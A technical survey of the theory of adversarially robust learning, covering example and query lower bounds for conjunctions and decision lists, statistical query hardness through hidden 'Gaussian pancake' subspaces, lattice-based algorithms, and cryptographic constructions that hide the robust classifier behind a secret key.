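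When $\rho=10$, the two conjunctions have 20 variables each. Suppose the learner gets 100,000 examples. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so the probability that both conjunctions label the whole sample 0 is $(1-2^{-20})^{200{,}000}\approx0.83$. A random input has at least ten ones among the 20 variables of $c_2$ with probability 0.588, so any hypothesis has a robust risk of at least about 0.29 against one of the targets. (Counting attacks on the variables of $c_1$ as well raises this to about 0.41.) If a coin flip chooses the target, the learner's expected robust risk is at least $0.83\times0.29\approx0.24$. Without an adversary the task is trivial, since a classifier that always outputs 0 errs on only about one input in a million.

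Ordinary learning of conjunctions takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. The lower bound for robust learning exceeds this once the adversary's budget is more than about half of $\log_2 n$. With 1,000 input bits and a budget of 100 flips, $2^{170}$ examples are not enough for robust learning. If the budget grows faster than $\log n$, the number of examples required grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

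An earlier lower bound by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody was exponential in $\rho^2/n$. It is informative only once the attacker can flip about $\sqrt n$ bits, but it covers a wider range of classes and distributions. The newer bound applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and halfspaces.

### Conjunctions tolerate log(n) flips

The standard learner for monotone conjunctions starts with the conjunction of all $n$ variables. For each example labeled 1, it deletes every variable that is 0 in that example. It never deletes a variable in the target. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that, with enough examples, this learner withstands on the order of $\log n$ bit flips under any log-Lipschitz distribution with a fixed $\alpha$. The reason differs for short and long targets.

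If the target is short, examples labeled 1 are common enough for the learner to delete every irrelevant variable. It then learns the target exactly, so its robust risk is zero.

When the target conjunction is long, the learner may never see an example labeled 1, so it may keep many irrelevant variables. But the learner's hypothesis contains all of the target's variables, so it can be wrong only where the target outputs 1. A typical input violates too many of the target's conditions for the attacker to reach such a point from it.

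For uniform inputs of 1,000 bits and a budget of ten flips, a direct calculation gives 30 variables as a suitable dividing line between short and long targets. A random input has a 4.9% probability of having at least 20 ones among 30 given variables, which is enough for ten flips to satisfy their conjunction. Longer conjunctions are harder to satisfy, so the robust risk for long targets is below 5%. For a target of at most 29 variables, an example shows that a given irrelevant variable can be deleted with probability at least $2^{-30}$, so about 12 billion examples are enough to delete all irrelevant variables with 99% probability. The constants in the published proof, which has to cover every log-Lipschitz distribution, would give a number nearer $10^{30}$. The lower bound shows only that 100,000 examples are too few.

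The adversary's budget matters for conjunctions because two of them can agree on almost all inputs even when most inputs are close to one where they disagree. In contrast, Gourdeau shows that two different parity functions disagree with probability at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ under an $\alpha$-log-Lipschitz distribution. If an ordinary learner outputs a parity with error below this value, it has found the target exactly, so the adversary can't cause an error with any budget. This is a little surprising, since flipping one bit can change the true label of every input. Majority functions are also exactly learnable under the uniform distribution, from about $n\log(n/\delta)$ examples, because each relevant bit is noticeably correlated with the label and the other bits are uncorrelated with it.

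### From conjunctions to decision lists

The argument for long conjunctions carries over to 1-decision lists. If two lists disagree rarely enough, they must give the same output on every input that triggers an early rule in both. To cause an error, the attacker has to push an input past many rules, which means making it satisfy a long conjunction.

For larger $k$, the textbook approach introduces a new variable for each possible condition, which turns a $k$-decision list into a 1-decision list. This fails under attack because an adversary who flips $\log n$ of the original bits can change on the order of $n$ new variables. A result for monotone $k$-decision lists came in 2021, and in 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues proved that $\log n$ flips are tolerable for all $k$-decision lists, for every fixed $k$ and every log-Lipschitz distribution.

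The proof concerns *k-CNF formulas*. Such a formula is a set of clauses that must all hold. Each clause has at most $k$ literals, which are bits or their negations, and holds if at least one of them is true. For example, "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_3$ or $x_4$)" is a 2-CNF formula. Suppose the target stops at its rule $i$ and the hypothesis stops at its rule $j$. The inputs that cause this fail all the earlier conditions in both lists, and an input fails a condition on $k$ bits when at least one of $k$ literals has the opposite value. So these inputs are exactly the ones that satisfy some $k$-CNF formula. The hypothesis errs on a union of polynomially many such sets.

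It remains to show that if few inputs satisfy a $k$-CNF formula, then few inputs lie within $\log n$ bit flips of satisfying it. The proof is by induction on $k$.

For $k=1$ the formula is a conjunction. If it is rarely true, it must have many literals, and a typical input violates too many of them for $\log n$ bit flips to fix.

For larger $k$, we choose clauses that share no variables until no more can be added. Then there are two cases.

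- **Many clauses.** If their number is at least a certain multiple of $\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon)$, a typical input violates a constant fraction of them. Each flip repairs at most one, because no variable appears in two of them. The attacker runs out of flips.
- **Few clauses.** Together they contain only a logarithmic number of variables, so there are only polynomially many ways to set those variables. Every other clause shares a variable with the chosen ones, since otherwise it would have been possible to add it. Fixing the shared variables therefore either satisfies a clause or shortens it by at least one literal. The formula splits into polynomially many formulas with clauses of at most $k-1$ literals, and the induction hypothesis applies to each.

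The resulting number of examples is polynomial, but its degree is too high for the general theorem to be a practical guide to training. Gourdeau and colleagues give the degree as of order $k\,8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$ in $n$ and $8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$ in $1/\varepsilon$. Under the uniform distribution with $k=2$, and ignoring the constant factor, that is $n^{32{,}768}$. The proof also appears to leave a factor of $k$ out of an exponent when counting the ways to set the chosen variables. Correcting this would raise the degree but still give a polynomial. Gourdeau obtains better bounds for 1-decision lists, 2-decision lists and monotone lists by other arguments.

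### Examples are the bottleneck, not computing time

All of these positive results use an ordinary learning algorithm, which for decision lists is one that Ronald Rivest published in 1987. The only change is to require an ordinary error so low that the region of errors stays small even after the attacker expands it by $\log n$ bit flips. The proof for 1-decision lists under the uniform distribution requires an ordinary error below $n^{-8}$, which for 100 input bits means less than one error in $10^{16}$ inputs.

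The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of examples, so it is efficient whenever the sample is polynomial in size. It never evaluates the robust loss or searches for attacks. The lower bound for conjunctions applies even to learners with unlimited computing time. For budgets that grow faster than $\log n$, conjunctions therefore belong to the third of the five possibilities, where an efficient robust classifier exists but identifying it takes too many examples. The same 2019 paper also turns any hard learning problem into a task where computing time is the obstacle.

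### Letting the learner ask questions

One remedy for missing labels is to allow the learner *membership queries*, which return the true label of any input it chooses. Monotone conjunctions then become easy to learn. The string of all ones always has label 1, so the learner can find the target by querying the $n$ strings with a single zero, the same strings that reveal a classifier's secret positions to an attacker. The learner is then robust to an attacker with any budget.

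When Baum and Lang tried a query-based method on handwritten characters in 1992, the algorithm often produced images that the people who had to label them could not recognize. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade later proposed *local* membership queries, which let the learner ask only about points within some radius of its training examples.

Gourdeau and colleagues found that, even with membership queries, learning general conjunctions robustly takes exponentially many examples or queries, whatever the radius. Under the uniform distribution, $2^\rho$ random examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ queries are not enough. The proof again uses two separate sets of $2\rho$ variables, but each variable may now appear plain or negated. This gives $2^{2\rho}$ possible conjunctions on each set and $2^{4\rho}$ pairs. Any input satisfies exactly one conjunction on each set, so an answer of 0 rules out fewer than $2^{2\rho+1}$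 pairs. With $\rho=10$, even 100,000 such answers rule out less than a fifth of the pairs, however the learner chooses its queries.

Unlike in the monotone case, the learner has no input to start from. Once it has an input labelled 1, it can test the bits one by one, but finding that input is like guessing a password. The proof does not work for monotone conjunctions because each set of variables has only one. The paper leaves open whether local membership queries make monotone conjunctions easier to learn.

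The same paper introduces a more powerful kind of question, the *local equivalence query*. The learner submits a hypothesis and one of its training examples. The answer either confirms that the hypothesis matches the target throughout a ball around the example, or gives a point in the ball where they differ.

The learner can fail if the radius of this ball is smaller than the attacker's budget $\rho$. Suppose all the data are copies of the all-zeros string, and the target is either $x_1\wedge\dots\wedge x_\rho$ or $x_1\wedge\dots\wedge x_{\rho+1}$. Both functions are 0 throughout the ball, so no query distinguishes them, but the attacker can set the first $\rho$ bits to 1 and reach a point where they differ.

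If the radius equals $\rho$, the learner can succeed on every distribution. For conjunctions, it starts with a hypothesis that contains all $2n$ literals and is therefore always 0. It then queries the ball around each example. Any point of disagreement has true label 1, so the learner deletes the literals that are false there, of which there is always at least one. Deleting literals only brings the hypothesis closer to the target, so an example that has passed once never needs another query. With $m$ examples, the learner makes at most $m+2n$ queries.

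There are about $3^n$ conjunctions on $n$ variables, because each variable can be plain, negated or absent. For 1,000 bits, 99% confidence and a robust risk of 5%, the formula for $m$ gives about 22,000 examples, and so at most about 24,000 queries. These figures hold for any distribution and any budget, whereas the calculation without queries gave 12 billion examples for ten flips and covered only uniform inputs.

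Most of the work falls to whoever answers the queries, who must search the whole ball and know the true labels in it. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the procedure to adversarial training, the common practice of attacking a model during training and adding the successful attacks to its training data. Adversarial training is an imperfect substitute, because a failed attack does not prove that the ball is free of errors.

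The procedure can also go on forever when inputs are real numbers. Even for a threshold on a line, the answers can keep supplying points ever closer to the true threshold. If the attacker can only work to a precision of $\tau$ on an interval of length $B$, the number of corrections for each example drops to about $\log_2(B/\tau)$.

### Is every ordinary learner robust to log(n) flips?

The results for conjunctions and decision lists led Gourdeau and colleagues to ask again, as they had in their 2021 paper, whether every PAC learner that needs only polynomially many examples is also robust to $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution when given a larger polynomial number of examples. The results for all the classes they had studied by 2022 suggested that it is, and they named halfspaces as the natural next case.

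For arbitrary classes, however, the answer is no, and an error-correcting code provides a counterexample. The Hamming code of length 127 contains one in 128 of all 127-bit strings, and every other string is one bit flip away from a codeword. Let $S$ be the set of 1,016-bit inputs whose eight 127-bit blocks are all codewords. The class contains only two functions, the constant 0 and the function that outputs 1 exactly on $S$.

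The two functions differ on a fraction $2^{-56}$ of all inputs, so a learner given uniformly random examples will almost never see one on which they differ. Yet the attacker can move any input into $S$ with at most eight flips, which is fewer than $\log_2 1{,}016 \approx 9.99$. The robust risk of each function against the other is therefore 1, and any hypothesis has a robust risk of at least 1/2 against one of them. With longer inputs and about $\log n$ blocks, the fraction of inputs in $S$ falls below every inverse polynomial in $n$, so no polynomial number of examples is enough. Without an attacker, a class of two functions is easy to learn under every distribution.

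The theorem on $k$-CNF formulas shows that the errors of a decision list can't be rare everywhere and still close to every input. The remaining question is which other natural classes have this property.

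## A task that statistical query algorithms cannot learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues described a task that is hard to learn robustly because of the computation required. Unlike conjunctions under a large budget, it needs only a modest number of examples. Their proof of this difficulty relies on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to statistical query algorithms, which include most standard learning methods.

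### The statistical query model

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s as a way to design learners that tolerate wrong labels, as Reyzin (2020) explains in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. The learner never sees an example. It submits a function $h$ that maps each input to a number between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns two numbers $u$ and $v$ with

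$$\big|u-\mathbb E_{x\sim D_0}[h(x)]\big|\le\tau,\qquad \big|v-\mathbb E_{x\sim D_1}[h(x)]\big|\le\tau .$$

For a spam filter, the learner might ask what fraction of the emails in each class contain the word "prize". Each answer can be off by up to $\tau$, and the errors can be as unhelpful as possible within that limit. The learner can base each query on earlier answers. Lower bounds in this model count only queries and don't limit the computation between them.

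Anyone with enough data can simulate the oracle by averaging $h$ over a sample. The average of 10,000 values between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.005, so it is usually within 0.01 of the true mean. In general, answering one query takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. Answering $T$ queries with a fresh sample for each takes about $T/\tau^2$ examples, times a logarithmic factor to make all the answers reliable at once.

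Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, fits this model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over the data of a function of a single example. Logistic regression, support vector machines and methods based on moments fit it for similar reasons.

How well the statistical query model describes gradient descent depends on the batch size and how coarsely the gradients are rounded. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, proved that with large batches and coarse rounding, gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. But with small batches and fine rounding, gradient descent on a specially designed network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. If the rounding step is 1/1024, the simulation works for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the equivalence needs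 batches well above a million. So a statistical query lower bound doesn't strictly prove that gradient descent fails, though it does show that the standard analysis of gradient descent can't succeed, as Wein (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*.

### Two distributions that look Gaussian on average

The hard task starts with two distributions on the real line, $A$ and $B$. It is easy to tell which of them a single sample $t$ came from, but both have exactly the same first $m$ moments (the averages of $t$, $t^2$ and so on up to $t^m$) as a standard Gaussian.

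Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method for approximating integrals, gives such distributions. It places probability on the zeros of a Hermite polynomial, and $j$ zeros match the first $2j-1$ Gaussian moments. With two zeros, the points are $-1$ and $1$, each with probability 1/2. The mean is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a Gaussian. With three zeros, the points are $-\sqrt3$, $0$ and $\sqrt3$, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the first five moments match. Every point of one distribution is more than 0.73 away from every point of the other.

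Bubeck and colleagues use $m$ zeros for $A$ and $m+1$ for $B$. The points of $A$ and $B$ then alternate along the line, with gaps of at least order $1/\sqrt m$. The researchers shrink the points slightly, to keep the overall variance at 1, and then blur each one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/m$. The blur leaves the first $m$ moments unchanged. It is much narrower than the gaps, so a number from $A$ falls near one of $A$'s points, except with probability exponentially small in $m$.

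### Hiding the difference in a subspace

Now let $U$ be a random $k$-dimensional subspace of $d$-dimensional space, unknown to the learner and spanned by perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$. An input of class 0 has independent coordinates, drawn from $A$ along these $k$ directions and from a standard Gaussian along the other $d-k$. Class 1 has the same form with $B$ in place of $A$.

If $k=1$, the inputs lie on thin parallel slabs perpendicular to $u_1$, known as "Gaussian pancakes", and the two classes occupy alternate slabs. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already used such a hidden direction to prove that other problems are hard for statistical query algorithms. But the slabs are only about $1/\sqrt m$ apart, and $m$ has to be large for the task to be hard, so an attacker can move an input from one class's slab to the other's with a tiny perturbation.

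More hidden directions increase the margin. Someone who knows $U$ can compute the $k$ inner products $\langle x,u_i\rangle$, check whether each is closer to a point of $A$ or of $B$, and take a majority vote. To change the vote, an attacker must shift a constant fraction of the $k$ coordinates by about $1/\sqrt m$ each. Such a change has Euclidean length of order $\sqrt{k/m}$, so $k$ must grow at least as fast as $m$ to keep the margin from shrinking as $m$ grows.

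The task uses only a finite family of nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the learner can restrict its search to those. The logarithm of their number is at most of order $d$, so the finite-list theorem implies that about $d$ examples are enough to find a robust classifier if computing time is unlimited.

### Why averages reveal almost nothing

Any polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the input coordinates has exactly the same average under both classes as under a standard Gaussian. Means, variances and correlations therefore contain no information about $U$. Other queries could still measure, for instance, how often $\langle x,w\rangle$ falls near a point of $A$ for some guessed direction $w$.

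That query works if $w$ is close to a hidden direction. But in 10,000 dimensions, a random guess has an inner product of only about 0.01 with any given hidden direction. The projection onto $w$ is then the hidden coordinate shrunk a hundredfold plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of almost 1, and the noise hides the slabs.

To extend this to all possible queries, let $a_U(x)$ be the relative difference at $x$ between the density of class 0 with hidden subspace $U$ and the standard Gaussian density. Two subspaces are hard to find with the same query if $\mathbb E[a_Ua_V]$, with the average taken over a Gaussian $x$, is small. For single directions $u$ and $v$ with inner product $r$, this average is

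$$\mathbb E[a_ua_v]=\sum_{j>m}\alpha_j^2\,r^j ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ measures how far $A$ departs from the Gaussian at degree $j$. The terms up to $j=m$ vanish because the moments match. With $r=0.01$ and $m=19$, the first remaining power is $r^{20}=10^{-40}$.

For $k$ directions, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the average is at most $\beta=m^{O(k)}$ if $U=V$ and at most $\beta'=m^{O(k)}d^{-\Omega(m)}$ if the subspaces differ. Suppose a query $h$ has an average more than $\tau$ above its Gaussian value for $q$ different subspaces. Adding up these differences and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

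$$q\tau<\mathbb E\Big[h\sum_U a_U\Big]\le\sqrt{\sum_{U,V}\mathbb E[a_Ua_V]}\le\sqrt{q\beta+q^2\beta'} ,$$

and therefore $q<\beta/(\tau^2-\beta')$, provided that $\tau^2>\beta'$. The same limit holds for averages below the Gaussian value, and for class 1.

So the oracle can answer each query as if both classes were standard Gaussians, and each answer rules out only a few of the $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ subspaces in the family. A learner that stops early has to output a classifier $f$ while many subspaces are still possible. But $f$ is also a possible query, so for almost all of these subspaces, the average of $f$ on each class is within $\tau$ of the same value. The accuracy of $f$ is then within $\tau$ of 1/2, even with no attacker.

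### The label-revealing coordinate

So far the task is hard to learn in any sense. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label. It equals 0 for class 0 and a small number $s$ for class 1. Standard methods for linear classifiers then succeed quickly.

Any learner that is robust to a perturbation budget above $s$ on the extended task would also solve the original one. Given the original classes, we can add the extra coordinate ourselves, because each query is evaluated on the two classes separately, and then run the robust learner to get a classifier $f$. To classify a new input $y$, we compute $f(0,y)$. If $y$ belongs to class 1, the point $(0,y)$ is $s$ away from the correct input $(s,y)$, so a robust $f$ outputs 1. Statistical query algorithms can't solve the original task efficiently, so they can't efficiently learn a robust classifier for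 the extended one either.

### The theorem and its quantities

However large $M$ is and however small $\varepsilon>0$ is, this construction gives a task with inputs of length about $\sqrt d$. Without an attacker, the task is learnable in polynomial time. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that withstands a Euclidean budget of $M$. Yet a statistical query algorithm needs $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries to learn one that withstands a budget of just $\varepsilon$. This holds even if $\tau$ is exponentially small in a power of $d$, which makes the answers far more precise than a polynomial number of examples could.

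A similar result holds if the attacker can change every coordinate by up to the budget. Bubeck and colleagues multiply each input by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm1$ and whose rows are perpendicular. Two inputs that were at Euclidean distance $M$ then differ by at least $M$ in some coordinate.

The theorem is asymptotic in $d$ and may have little bearing on dimensions that occur in practice. The bound on $\beta'$ is useful only if $k\log m$ is smaller than $m\log d$ by a constant factor, which limits the margin $\sqrt{k/m}$ to about $\sqrt{\log d/\log m}$. If $m=d^\gamma$, this limit is $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$. Ignoring constants, a margin of 5 requires $\gamma=1/25$, and $m$ then reaches 10 only when $d=10^{25}$. Bubeck and colleagues can make the margin grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{\log d}$, but the bound on the precision is then weaker. They left open how large a margin would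 guarantee that an efficient learner exists.

### Algorithms that use single examples

Some efficient algorithms are not statistical query algorithms. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, which can learn parity functions. A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries for this task, because any two distinct parity functions among the $2^n$ on $n$ bits are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. But each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the function from roughly $n$ examples. This method relies on every equation being correct, so it fails when a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

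Nearest-neighbour classification also uses single examples, but Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail on their task because the distances from a new input to the two classes have very similar distributions. They believed the task was hard for every efficient algorithm. In 2018, the only known problems with exponential statistical query hardness and a polynomial-time solution involved linear equations over finite fields, as parity does. Their task uses real numbers, so they wrote that an efficient algorithm for it "would be a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

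### Lattice reduction and the role of noise

Three years later, two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms for a closely related problem with real numbers. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) considered infinitely thin, equally spaced pancakes. Each example $z_i$ then satisfies $\langle z_i,u\rangle=ax_i$ for a known spacing $a$ and an unknown whole number $x_i$.

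Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions satisfy some linear relation $\sum_i\lambda_iz_i=0$, and the algorithm can compute its coefficients. Taking the inner product with $u$ and dividing by $a$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\lambda_ix_i=0 .$$

The hidden direction no longer appears, so only the whole numbers $x_i$ are unknown. The algorithm finds them with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) method, which looks for short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. It then solves linear equations to find $u$. The procedure needs only $d+1$ examples, while earlier efficient algorithms needed on the order of $d^2$.

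The algorithm in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) also handles unequally spaced slabs, including slabs at the zeros of a Hermite polynomial. It tolerates some thickness, but for $m$ arbitrary positions the limit is of order $2^{-dm^2}$. With $d=100$ and $m=10$, that is about $10^{-3000}$ if we ignore constants, while the blur in the robust learning task is 1/10. Both algorithms also assume that the data are Gaussian in every direction except one, but the task has $k$ hidden directions. So neither algorithm solves the task, and Zadik and colleagues say that theirs does not bypass the known statistical query bounds for pancakes of non-negligible thickness.

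Those bounds did not yet cover infinitely thin pancakes, so at first it was unclear whether lattice reduction had solved any problem proven hard for statistical queries. Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, proved the first such case they knew of. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, then showed that matching moments are enough to make the problem hard for statistical queries, however thin the pancakes are. Finite fields are therefore no longer the only exception. Without the blur and with just one hidden direction, the robust learning task would still be hard for statistical queries, but the LLL method would find the direction in polynomial time.

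There is good evidence that pancake problems with the blur are hard for all efficient algorithms. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that equally spaced pancakes with polynomially small thickness are hard to detect if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Gupte and colleagues later showed hardness assuming that the learning-with-errors problem is hard, as *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) recounts. These reductions don't directly cover the robust learning task, which has unequal spacing and many hidden directions.

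*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) added evidence that doesn't depend on lattices. It studies tests that compute a polynomial of the whole sample and compare it with a threshold. To detect a single hidden direction along which the first $m$ moments match a Gaussian's, such a test needs either about $d^{m/4}$ examples or a polynomial whose degree grows as a power of $d$.

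These predictions can be wrong even when the data are noisy. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) presents a problem that low-degree polynomials fail to solve but a simple, noise-tolerant algorithm solves. In one version, a small fraction of the examples lie on a hidden line through the origin, and the algorithm looks for two examples that are almost parallel. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that efficient statistical query algorithms fail on this problem too.

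Their algorithm is unlikely to help with pancakes. Two points are enough to reveal a line, but a slab extends in $d-1$ dimensions, so a search for linear dependence would need about $d$ examples from the same slab. The probability that a random group of that size comes from a single slab is exponentially small in $d$.

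## Hiding the robust classifier behind a cryptographic key

The pancake task is hard for statistical query algorithms, but another kind of efficient algorithm might still solve it. Later in 2018, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is hard for every efficient learner if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. In this task, the robust classifier contains a secret key. A modest number of examples determines the key, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it from them. Two later constructions use the same idea with weaker assumptions.

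### Random strings and the Blum–Blum–Shub generator

No efficient classifier can distinguish the outputs of an ordinary pseudorandom generator from random strings. Bubeck and colleagues therefore used a generator with a trapdoor, Blum–Blum–Shub (1986).

The generator uses a public number $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A number is a square modulo $N$ if it is the remainder of some $y^2$ after division by $N$. With a few exceptions, every square has four square roots modulo $N$, and exactly one of these, the special root, is itself a square. The generator computes a square $x_0$ from a random seed and then takes special roots repeatedly, so $x_1$ is the special root of $x_0$, $x_2$ is the special root of $x_1$, and so on. It outputs the seed followed by the parities of $x_1,x_2,\dots$ (1 for odd, 0 for even).

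For example, let $N=7\cdot11=77$ and $x_0=4$. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is itself a square modulo 77. Repeating this step from 9 gives 25 and then 16, so the parities of 9, 25 and 16 are 1, 1 and 0.

Anyone who knows the factors can find special roots quickly by raising $x$ to the power $(p+1)/4$ modulo $p$ and to the power $(q+1)/4$ modulo $q$. For $x=4$ this gives $4^2=16$, which is 2 modulo 7, and $4^3=64$, which is 9 modulo 11. The only number below 77 with these two remainders is 9.

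Without the factors of $N$, even the parity of the next root is hard to predict. Suppose we want to know whether a number $t$ is a square modulo $N$, and $t$ has passed an easy preliminary test that half of all numbers fail. Then exactly one of $t$ and $N-t$ is a square, and that one is the special root of $t^2$. Their sum, $N$, is odd, so one is even and the other is odd. An algorithm that predicts the parity of the special root of $t^2$ therefore decides whether $t$ is a square. The *quadratic residuosity assumption* is that no efficient algorithm can decide this without the factors of $N$. A standard argument extends this hardness from a single parity to the whole output.

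Class 0 consists of random strings and class 1 of the generator's outputs. Each example begins with an extra coordinate that reveals its label. The ordinary classifier reads that coordinate, and the attacker sets it to 0. The robust classifier ignores it, uses the factors of $N$ to recompute the parities from the seed, and checks whether they match. Each $N$ gives one candidate classifier, so by the finite-list theorem, a learner with unlimited time can succeed with a number of examples proportional to the length of $N$. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient learner does noticeably better than chance on every task in the family once the attacker has erased the label.

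### The flaw in the claim of maximal robustness

Bubeck and colleagues stated that their robust classifier is efficient and withstands perturbations about as large as the inputs. Their argument for each property is correct, but Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the two arguments concern different classifiers. A classifier with unlimited time can tolerate flips in a constant fraction of the input, as it can for an ordinary pseudorandom generator. The efficient classifier uses the factors of $N$, and Bubeck and colleagues showed only that it works on unaltered inputs.

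Flips among the parities do little harm to the efficient classifier. It can count how many of the received parities disagree with the recomputed ones, and for a random string about half do. A flip in the seed is much worse, because it generally leads to a different $x_0$ and an unrelated series of parities. (In the small example, starting from 16 instead of 4 gives 0, 1, 1.) The only known remedy is to try every seed within the attacker's budget. For a 2,048-bit seed, that means about 2.1 million candidates with two flips and about $3.5\times10^{26}$ with ten.

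This search takes polynomial time if the number of flips is fixed, but not if it grows with the length of the input. With a fixed number of flips, the task is still an example of the fourth possibility, where an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find it. With a growing number, it might instead be an example of the second, where no efficient robust classifier exists. In the abstract of their 2019 published version, Bubeck and colleagues claim only that robust learning for large perturbations is possible in the information-theoretic sense, and the flaw does not affect that claim.

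Degwekar and colleagues asked whether the factors of $N$ still help if the attacker deletes the one number that the generator reveals in full. Cryptographers had already asked a similar question about the Micali–Schnorr generator, a relative of Blum–Blum–Shub that never reveals a number in full. An international standard recommends particular values of $N$ for it, and whoever chose them could know the factors. In *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, Davis, Green and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this knowledge would allow an attack. They found weaknesses in some related generators and some parameter choices, but left the general question open. They also proved that the design would remain secure if its central function were a random permutation that anyone could invert. An attack would therefore have to exploit the algebra of modular arithmetic, not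 just the ability to compute roots.

For robust learning, it is easier to protect the string with an error-correcting code. The robust classifier decodes its input to undo the attacker's changes, then uses the key on the recovered string. Degwekar and colleagues realised that with this code, the task no longer needs a trapdoor generator.

### A pseudorandom function inside an error-correcting code

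Their task uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$ that maps $n-1$ bits to a single bit and has a secret key $k$. It also uses a code $C$ that turns $n$ bits into $m$ bits, where $m$ is proportional to $n$, and has an efficient decoder that corrects any $m/8$ flips. For a uniformly random $x$, the two classes are

$$D_0:\ \big(0,\;C(x,F_k(x))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\;C(x,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

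The codeword encodes $x$ and one more bit. That bit is the function's value at $x$ in class 0 and the opposite value in class 1. Kearns and Valiant had used the same pairs, without the code, as an example of a learning task that is hard in the ordinary sense.

A toy version shows how the parts fit together. Let $x$ have two bits, let the code repeat every bit five times, and let $F_k(x)=k_1x_1+k_2x_2$ modulo 2. With the key $k=11$, the function outputs 1 exactly when the two bits of $x$ differ. There are eight possible inputs:

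| $x$ | $F_k(x)$ | Input of class 0 | Input of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 00000 00000 00000 | 1 00000 00000 11111 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 00000 11111 11111 | 1 00000 11111 00000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 11111 00000 11111 | 1 11111 00000 00000 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 11111 11111 00000 | 1 11111 11111 11111 |

Suppose the attacker may flip two bits and receives the class 1 input for $x=10$. Flipping the label-revealing coordinate and one bit of the last block gives 0 11111 00000 10000. The ordinary classifier reads the first bit and outputs 0, which is wrong. The key holder takes the majority in each block and gets 1, 0, 0, so $x=10$ and the final bit is 0. This bit differs from $F_k(10)=1$, so the key holder correctly outputs 1.

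A learner without the key can also decode the blocks, but it lacks the value of $F_k(10)$. In the toy version it can get this value easily, either from an earlier example with the same $x$ or by adding the values at 01 and 11. If $x$ has 128 bits, the learner will almost certainly never see the same $x$ twice, and no efficient algorithm can infer new values of a pseudorandom function from old ones.

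### Proof that the key holder succeeds and the learner has to guess

The key holder's classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to a pair $(x,c)$, and outputs 0 if $c=F_k(x)$ and 1 otherwise. An attacker who flips at most $m/8$ bits changes at most $m/8$ bits of the codeword, so the decoder still recovers $(x,c)$ exactly. The classifier is therefore correct at every point in the ball around every input, so its robust risk is zero.

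Now suppose that an efficient learner produces a classifier $h$ that is correct with probability $1/2+\gamma$ after the attacker has set the first bit to 0. We can use the learner to test whether an unknown function $g$ is pseudorandom or truly random, given only the ability to look up its values:

1. Choose random strings $x_i$ and random labels $b_i$, and look up each $g(x_i)$. Encode $x_i$ together with $g(x_i)$ if $b_i=0$, or with $1-g(x_i)$ if $b_i=1$, and put $b_i$ in front.
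2. Give these examples to the learner and receive $h$.
3. Make one more codeword in the same way from a fresh $x$ and a fresh label $b$, but put 0 in front. Check whether $h$ outputs $b$.

If $g=F_k$, the learner has received exactly the data it expects, and $h$ is correct with probability $1/2+\gamma$.

If $g$ is truly random and $x$ did not occur among the examples, then $g(x)$ is a uniformly random bit, independent of the examples. The bit inside the codeword is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $b$ is, so the codeword contains no information about $b$, and $h$ is correct with probability exactly 1/2. The probability that $x$ did occur among $q$ examples is at most $q/2^{n-1}$, which is about $3\times10^{-27}$ for a trillion examples and 128-bit strings.

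The test therefore distinguishes $F_k$ from a random function with advantage almost $\gamma$. Since $F_k$ is pseudorandom, $\gamma$ must be smaller than any inverse polynomial in $n$. So the learner does no better than guessing, even though the attacker flips at most one bit and the key holder could tolerate $m/8$ flips.

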